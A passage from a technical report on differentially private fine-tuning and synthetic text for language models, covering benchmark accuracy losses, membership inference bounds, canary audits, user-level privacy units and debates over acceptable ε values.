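These figures come from the detailed tables in *ContinuousBench* (2026). Its main text gives different figures for the private models, such as 13.7% for the creatures at ε = 100, but a co-author's online summary matches the tables.

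Synthetic text generated without privacy kept more than 90% of the possible gain on both collections, so writing the facts into new documents and learning them again loses little. At ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, private synthetic text kept 3% of the gain on the creatures and 21% on the news. Direct private training on the real documents did only slightly better, so most of the loss occurs while the model learns from the private documents under clipping and noise.

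Private Evolution did worse still. With the one-billion-parameter model at ε = 10, it scored 0.2% on the creatures and 9.3% on the news, below the untrained model's 1.0% and 9.6%. A privately fine-tuned generator of the same size reached 1.9% and 14.5%. Private Evolution had done better on the ICLR reviews and the PubMed abstracts, but there the generator's training had already covered the subject. Here the facts are new, so the language model can't generate them. Its articles about the creatures had the right style and listed plausible abilities, but most described creatures that aren't in the collection.

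### Facts, labels and clipping

The news results improve considerably for facts that appear in more articles. The table again gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma 3 4B.

| Articles that contain the answer | Questions | No training | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | Real articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 560 | 14.1 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 70.4 |
| 400 or more | 266 | 14.7 | 25.2 | 36.5 | 83.5 |
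| 600 or more | 133 | 16.5 | 28.6 | 47.4 | 91.0 |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 63.0 | 88.9 |

At ε = 10, the share of the possible gain rises from 10% in the first row to 33% in the last, though the last row is based on only 54 questions. Each fact is like a rare class with its own number of supporting records, and 200 records out of 200,000 are too few.

Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is part of the cause. The model predicts names and numbers poorly, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shortens most. The generator then learns the style of the documents better than their facts. MAUVE scores, which measure the similarity between collections of text, are consistent with this explanation. For the creatures, the score fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10, while the share of correct answers fell from 92.5% to 2.9%.

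The explanation is plausible but untested. One difficulty is that DP-SGD clips the gradient of a whole document by one factor, so it can't reduce the weight of a name relative to the words around it. It can only reduce the influence of documents with many unfamiliar names relative to documents with few, and nearly every document about the creatures has many. Noise alone might explain the result. All 200,000 documents push the model towards the same style, but only about 200 push it towards any one fact, and the noise is equally strong for both. A run with clipping and no noise would help to tell the two explanations apart.

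These results are less discouraging for text classification than they look. Liu and colleagues chose question answering partly because classification accuracy can improve when synthetic text captures only the general style and the words associated with each label. They consider this a weakness of classification as a test, but a classifier needs those patterns. The phrases that distinguish a favourable review from a critical one recur in thousands of ICLR reviews, and private synthetic text kept 39% of the possible gain on those reviews at ε = 10. The failure on new facts matters more when labels depend on specific information, such as a diagnostic code based on the name of a new drug. The benchmark contains no classification task, so this is an inference from the differences between question answering and classification.

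### What a report of the trade-off must state

Liu and colleagues' own ICLR experiment makes a good test case for what a reader needs to know about a private classifier.

| Information | ICLR ratings, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|
| Private accuracy | 55.4% |
| Majority-class baseline | 32.0% (from the class counts) |
| No-private-data baseline | 51.3% |
| Non-private ceiling | 61.9% |
| Macro-F1 | Missing |
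| Variation between training runs | Missing |
| ε and δ | ε = 10, δ missing |
| Unit of protection | One review |
| Age of the test data | 2023, older than the model |

Macro-F1 matters because the prompted model and private training both do worst on the rarest rating, strong reject. Averaged over all prompts, Gemma 3 4B recognised only 20% of the strong rejects. Training on the real reviews could therefore help most with this rating, but only 50 of the training reviews have it, and the accuracy figures can't show whether private training helped with them.

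Experiments need several runs with different random seeds because the noise, the sampling and the generated text change from run to run. Sun and colleagues trained with three seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals. On financial news at ε = 2, one generator's text gave a score of 65.3 ± 23.1, so the interval extends almost to the majority-class baseline of 41.1. They found no consistent relationship between ε and performance on most of their datasets. They suspect that the generators make poor use of larger budgets, but with intervals this wide, even a real effect of ε would be hard to see.

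Mokhtari and colleagues propose that researchers report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, with δ set to the largest power of ten that doesn't exceed one over the number of training records, which is 0.0001 for the ICLR reviews. They also ask researchers to name the accountant they used, since a tighter one can give a lower ε for the same training run. The reported ε should also include any tuning on the private data.

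The unit of the privacy budget needs stating because a small budget per document can still mean a weak guarantee per person. Liu and colleagues regard a fact that appears in hundreds of independent records as general knowledge that private training should be free to learn, though they acknowledge that the threshold is unsettled. Their argument depends on the records being about different people, because two hundred notes about a single patient would make that patient's diagnosis just as easy to learn.

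Test data that is older than the model can raise every score, including the no-private-data baseline, because the model may have seen it in pretraining. Sun and colleagues searched a large public web corpus for supposedly private documents and found 9.5% of the patients' posts about drug side effects, even though access to that dataset is restricted. Those posts were Private Evolution's one clear success in the earlier comparison on specialist text. Across their datasets, private synthetic text resembled the real documents more closely when more of the real documents were in the corpus. In a controlled experiment with a model whose pretraining text is public, increasing the proportion of already-seen documents in the private data had a modest effect, improving the classifiers by up to 3.4%.

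Liu and colleagues plan to replace the collections in ContinuousBench every quarter, but in July 2026 its release page still listed news from September 2025. More recent training text may already contain some of the answers, so users should measure each new model's score before training it on the benchmark's data.

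## What a given budget protects against

Clipping and noise reduce accuracy, but they limit what an attacker can learn about one record. Researchers usually express this limit as the highest success rate a membership inference attack could achieve.

### The best possible attack

If a document is as likely to be in the training set as not, and δ is zero, the betting odds in the first section cap the attacker's success rate at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives this formula from the definition of differential privacy. The cap is 73.1% for ε = 1, 98.2% for ε = 4 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Some procedures reach it. For example, a reviewer who answers a yes-or-no question by randomised response at ε = 1 gives the true answer 73.1% of the time.

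DP-SGD protects records much better than that at the same ε. A single pair of ε and δ is compatible with many procedures, and the cap has to allow for the leakiest of them. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, propose reporting a different number, μ. It is the parameter of the Gaussian differential privacy described in the accounting section, and the central-limit formula given there can make it too small. Gomez and colleagues instead take the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs from a numerical accountant and find the smallest μ that never understates the risk. An attacker who accepts a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can then detect at most this share of the true members:

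$$1-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\right).$$

The table applies this to ε = 1, 4 and 8 at δ = $10^{-5}$, using the values of μ from their conversion table. AUC measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members, and random guessing gives 50%.

| ε | Best success rate, from ε alone | μ | Best success rate, from μ | Best AUC, from μ | Members found at 1% false alarms, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
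| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 | 55% | 58% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.92 | 68% | 74% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 80% | 88% | 26% |

For an image classifier trained at ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues found that no attack with a 10% false alarm rate could detect more than 61% of the training set's members. The (ε, δ) pair alone gives a limit of 99.95%. The curve relating false alarms to detection also limits other attacks. If an attacker could guess a patient's diagnosis correctly 10% of the time without the model, access to a model with μ = 0.92 could raise that to 36% at most.

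μ also makes budgets with different δ comparable. For example, a Gaussian release with ε = 8 at δ = $10^{-9}$ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = $10^{-5}$.

The lower ceilings don't apply to every method in this report. For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb is that μ describes the guarantee almost perfectly if σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. The ICLR run, with σ = 1 and 328 steps, meets neither condition, so its μ would still be a valid bound but might overstate the risk. For noisy voting like PATE's, nobody has found an exact curve. If a method is known only to satisfy ε = 1 with δ = 0, the conversion gives μ = 1.23, more than four times the value for DP-SGD.

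### Attacks on privately fine-tuned language models

These bounds assume an attacker who knows every record except the one under attack, and real attackers know less. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) ran two realistic attacks on GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models in four ways: training all the weights, LoRA, prefix-tuning (which learns artificial vectors for every layer) and P-tuning (which learns them only for the input).

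The first attack was membership inference on 10,000 news items from AG News, with 1,000 items from the test set as non-members. The attacker has the fine-tuned model write text and trains a reference model on it. The attacker then rewords each news item slightly and measures how much the probability that each model assigns to it changes. Rewording an item that the fine-tuned model has memorised should lower its probability more under that model than under the reference model.

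Without differential privacy, the attack's AUC was 97.8% when all the weights were trained and above 80% for LoRA, but only about 60% for prefix-tuning and P-tuning. With differential privacy, the AUC fell to about 58% for all four methods, and tightening the budget further made little difference.

The attack's 58% AUC may not all come from leakage. At ε = 1 the best possible AUC in the table is also 58%, and a realistic attack should do worse than that. If the score really stays at 58% down to ε = 1, some of it probably comes from something else, such as small differences between the AG News training and test sets.

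For the second attack, Du and colleagues planted a sentence containing a secret code in Wikipedia text and tried to make the model complete it. They had the model generate 1,000 candidate codes and ranked the true code among them, which gives a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true code}).$$

With 1,000 candidates, the maximum exposure is about 10. Full fine-tuning and LoRA reached this maximum when trained without privacy, meaning the model printed the code. Private training reduced exposure sharply, even at ε = 50.

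This is more protection than the guarantee provided, because the guarantee covered only one training sample at a time and the planted sentence made up 0.25% of the samples, or about 92 copies.

Du and colleagues measured the effect of privacy on perplexity rather than on classification accuracy. Perplexity rose for every method as ε fell. It rose least for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and so much for prefix-tuning that they advise against using that method with privacy. Prefix-tuning also did worse on the larger GPT-2 than on the smaller one, while the other three methods did better on the larger one. They rate full fine-tuning as the best compromise and suggest that noise does less harm when it is spread over more parameters. That explanation is doubtful, because DP-SGD adds noise of the same size to every trained parameter, however many there are. The ranking also differs from the RoBERTa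 results described earlier, where LoRA beat full fine-tuning on classification.

### Auditing with planted records

The planted sentence is an example of a canary, an invented record that an auditor adds to the training data to see whether it leaks. Canaries can also test whether a stated ε is true. The auditor trains many models, half of them with the canary, and has an attack guess which is which. Rearranging the inequality for false alarms and missed records from the first section gives a lower bound on the real ε:

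$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1-\delta-P_{FN}}{P_{FP}}.$$

Suppose the attack finds the canary in 60% of the models trained on it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. The real ε is then at least ln 60 ≈ 4.1. If the conference had reported an ε of 3.6, it would know that the code or the accounting was wrong, for example because shuffled batches were reported as random sampling.

An audit needs many training runs to establish a high lower bound on ε. With 100 models trained on a target record, 100 trained without it, and an attack that never errs, the auditor can only be confident that the attack's error rates are below about 3%, which means ε is at least about 3.5. A failed attack is not evidence of privacy, since a better attack might succeed.

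Audit results also depend on the choice of canary. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits in which the attacker may design the entire training set come close to the ε that numerical accountants compute, so the theoretical ceilings are nearly exact in the worst case. Such datasets look nothing like peer reviews, though. Audits of synthetic text have used less extreme canaries, repeated 12 to 16 times in the training data, and reported AUCs of 62% to 77%. These AUCs indicate how far a model can memorise an artificial text, but they don't measure how exposed a real document is.

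### Rare records in private synthetic text

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, instead used real records that they expected to be vulnerable. They audited four datasets: 604 hospital discharge summaries, 5,102 patients' posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legal documents. In each, they picked outliers, whose embeddings lie far from the average, and records with rare labels or combinations of labels. For the discharge summaries, the rare group was patients with at least eight of the listed illnesses.

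The experiment used 100 synthetic datasets for each setting, and the private data included one target record for about half of them. The attacker sees the synthetic text and the target, and guesses whether the target was used. The attack compares the two with 32 scores, such as overlap in short strings of characters or distance between embeddings. Giving the attacker similar documents or access to the generator changed the average AUC by less than a point.

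The table shows results with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned with DP-SGD, as the generator. Each pair of figures gives the AUC and the share of members found at a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Documents | Targets | No privacy | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Outliers | 63.6%, 14% | 61.5%, 9% |
| Discharge summaries | Rare labels | 77.1%, 28% | 58.3%, 3% |
| Patients' posts | Outliers | 80.4%, 53% | 60.1%, 11% |
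| Patients' posts | Rare labels | 85.7%, 59% | 58.4%, 11% |
| Financial news | Outliers | 78.9%, 34% | 64.7%, 5% |
| EU legal documents | Outliers | 83.4%, 61% | 57.9%, 9% |
| EU legal documents | Rare labels | 63.8%, 23% | 57.1%, 6% |

Without differential privacy, synthetic text is unsafe for these records. An attacker who sees only the synthetic posts can pick out 49% of the real records in the rare group, and one who can also run the generator can pick out 59%, as the table shows. Setting ε = 1 removes most of this risk.

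Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every budget, but their figures probably overstate it because they report whichever of the 32 scores worked best in hindsight. With about 50 datasets of each kind, a useless attack has an AUC of 50% give or take about five points, so the best of 32 useless scores could easily reach 60%. Private Evolution and a third generator also scored around 60% with or without noise. On financial news, the AUC at ε = 0.5 was 65%. The theoretical maximum for DP-SGD at that budget is about 58%, even if the test counts as replacing a record, so part of the 65% must come from luck or a fault in the guarantee.

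The same doubt applies to Sun and colleagues' finding that the remaining leakage is concentrated in a small share of records. Under DP-SGD, the top tenth of target records accounted for about 40% of the measured leakage. If the leakage scores were normally distributed noise around zero, the top tenth would account for about 44%. They also found that no feature of a record, such as its length or rarity, predicted whether it would leak, and that the vulnerable records changed from one release to the next. Both results would also be expected if the scores were noise.

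Their best evidence that privacy protects unusual records less comes from a test that ran the same attack on a mix of outliers and random records. On patients' posts at ε = 4, the attack's AUC was 12.7 points higher for the outliers than for the random records, with a confidence interval from 2 to 24 points. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack found 7% of the outliers and 3% of the random records, a difference that could be chance. A gap between the two groups is consistent with the guarantee, which sets the same limit for every record. Ordinary records are further below that limit because many similar documents hide them.

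### A reviewer who wrote three reviews

All these figures protect one document. If a reviewer wrote three of the reviews, an attacker may ask whether any of that reviewer's work was in the training set, and removing the reviewer changes three records. One can apply the definition three times. Let $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ be the dataset after removing one, two and three of the reviews. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[M(D)\in S]&\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]+\delta\\&\le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta\\&\le e^{3\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_3)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon})\,\delta .\end{aligned}$$

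With ε = 4 and δ = $10^{-5}$ per review, the guarantee for a reviewer with three reviews is ε = 12 and δ = $10^{-5}$ × (1 + 54.6 + 2,981) ≈ 0.03. That δ would permit a procedure that publishes all three reviews in full 3% of the time. For a reviewer with four reviews, about the average at ICLR 2026, δ is 1.7. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

The bound is loose because it again starts from a single (ε, δ) pair. If the run's curve is close to Gaussian, a group of three reviews has three times the μ of one review, 2.76 instead of 0.92. At ε = 12 this gives a δ of about 0.0007, compared with 0.03 from the bound. The protection is still weak, because the best attack is right 92% of the time, compared with 68% for one review. At 1% false alarms, it can detect 67% of reviewers with three reviews, compared with 8% of those with one. To give a reviewer with three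 reviews the protection that ε = 4 gives a single review, the conference would have to train at an ε of about 1.2 per review.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares this group approach with user-wise DP-SGD, which treats each person as one record. Each training step samples reviewers instead of reviews, combines each reviewer's gradients into one, and clips the result, so the guarantee is the same for everyone, however much they wrote.

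Treating each reviewer as one record makes the dataset smaller. Suppose the 8,396 ICLR reviews came from 2,099 reviewers who wrote four each. A batch of 256 reviewers would then be four times as large a share of the dataset as a batch of 256 reviews. By the central-limit formula, σ would have to rise from 1 to about 3.1 to keep the same μ over 328 steps. Averaging over four reviews makes each reviewer's gradient less variable, which would offset some of the effect of the added noise.

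A simpler method keeps one review per reviewer, so that protecting a review protects the reviewer. The earlier results with 2,000 ICLR reviews suggest that discarding the other reviews would reduce accuracy. Even without noise, the smaller dataset lowered accuracy by about ten points on subject area and three on ratings. Neither calculation measures the accuracy of a private reviewer-level classifier, but both suggest it would be hard to train one on so few reviewers.

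### Text that others wrote about a person

Grouping documents by author doesn't protect the people the documents describe. For example, doctors write the notes about a patient, and several reviewers comment on one author's paper. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss this problem for emails. If each record is a single email, a secret that appears in several emails has little protection. If each record is everything a user sent, the secrets in emails the user received are still exposed.

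The remedy they describe is to attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients, then select a subset of emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times. A conference could likewise attribute each review to the reviewer and all the paper's authors. A low limit would discard many reviews, because once a prolific author reaches it, the remaining reviews of that author's papers must be dropped. A high limit would let one person appear in many reviews, which brings back the group problem.

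For clinical notes, the sensible unit to protect is normally the patient, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues merged each patient's X-ray reports into one record. Merging works only if the hospital can tell which notes belong to the same patient. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that true person-level privacy would require every example to be perfectly labeled with each real person involved, and that such labels almost never exist. They still recommend protecting users, or larger units, whenever possible. Hospitals that pool their notes might want to protect each hospital's entire dataset, but private fine-tuning would then need data from tens of thousands of hospitals.

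### Which ε is acceptable

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* as Special Publication 800-226. In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais (2023) wrote that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They noted that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that the upper end of this range doesn't always provide meaningful privacy.

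NIST published the final version of its guidance in March 2025. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) says the guidance cites one study as finding that a budget of 0.1 is generally strong and that values below 1 are reasonable, and that it repeats the warning about the upper end. The guidance sets no legal limit. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, said when NIST released it, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." He added that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise.

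Critics doubt that large budgets give meaningful protection. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that loose implementations provide no real guarantee, yet most of their developers call the data "DP-protected" without testing how much privacy they achieved. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites a related warning that machine learning typically reaches acceptable accuracy only at values of ε too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. Results from the private classifiers in this report partly support that warning. On the ICLR reviews and hospital notes, even budgets of 4 to 10 often removed most of the accuracy that the private text could add.

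Others answer that large budgets still stop the attacks people can carry out in practice. Examples include Du and colleagues' results at ε = 50 and Wunderlich and colleagues' failed attack on a classifier at ε = 33,731. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites tests by the US Census Bureau in which a larger ε still protected against an attack. It recommends measuring privacy empirically but warns, as the critics do, that people may use the label "differential privacy" to imply a guarantee that a large budget doesn't give.

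Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) disagreed just as widely, mentioning ε values from 0.001 to 20. Five considered ε up to 4 common or ideal, one said that "above 10 is basically no privacy", and another would accept 20 for data with many dimensions. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below 10 reasonable and those below 1 strong.

Some of this disagreement comes from judging every method by ε alone. DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = $10^{-5}$ limits the best attack to an 80% success rate, which is weak protection but not meaningless. If a method satisfies only the definition of differential privacy at the same budget, an attack could succeed 99.97% of the time, and critics who call the protection meaningless are right. They are also right about DP-SGD if one person contributed many records.

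Failed attacks are limited evidence that a large ε is safe, because each shows only that a known method didn't work on one model. The mathematical bound also covers future attacks, which matters because a published classifier can't be withdrawn when a better attack appears. Attack tests are therefore a good reason to trust a model more than its ε alone justifies, but they are a poor reason to choose a large ε.

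### Budgets in use

Few published budgets concern text. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of heart disease, cites an ε of about 8 for learning on the iPhone keyboard but gives no δ or unit of privacy. If a budget covers only one contribution or one day, the total privacy loss for a person who types every day can be much larger.

The same study cites ε = 17.14 for the 2020 US census, which published statistics, not text. Gomez and colleagues calculated μ = 2.70 for a version of the census algorithm with the budget that the Census Bureau released in August 2022. This is close to the μ = 2.76 for the reviewer with three reviews, and would let a perfectly informed attacker be right about 91% of the time.

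Outsiders usually have to trust a company's stated ε, and errors such as shuffled batches can make it wrong without anyone noticing. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* introduced a system that learns from data on many devices and has a privacy guarantee outsiders can verify. The system also moves computation from the devices to servers, which speeds up training and improves accuracy.
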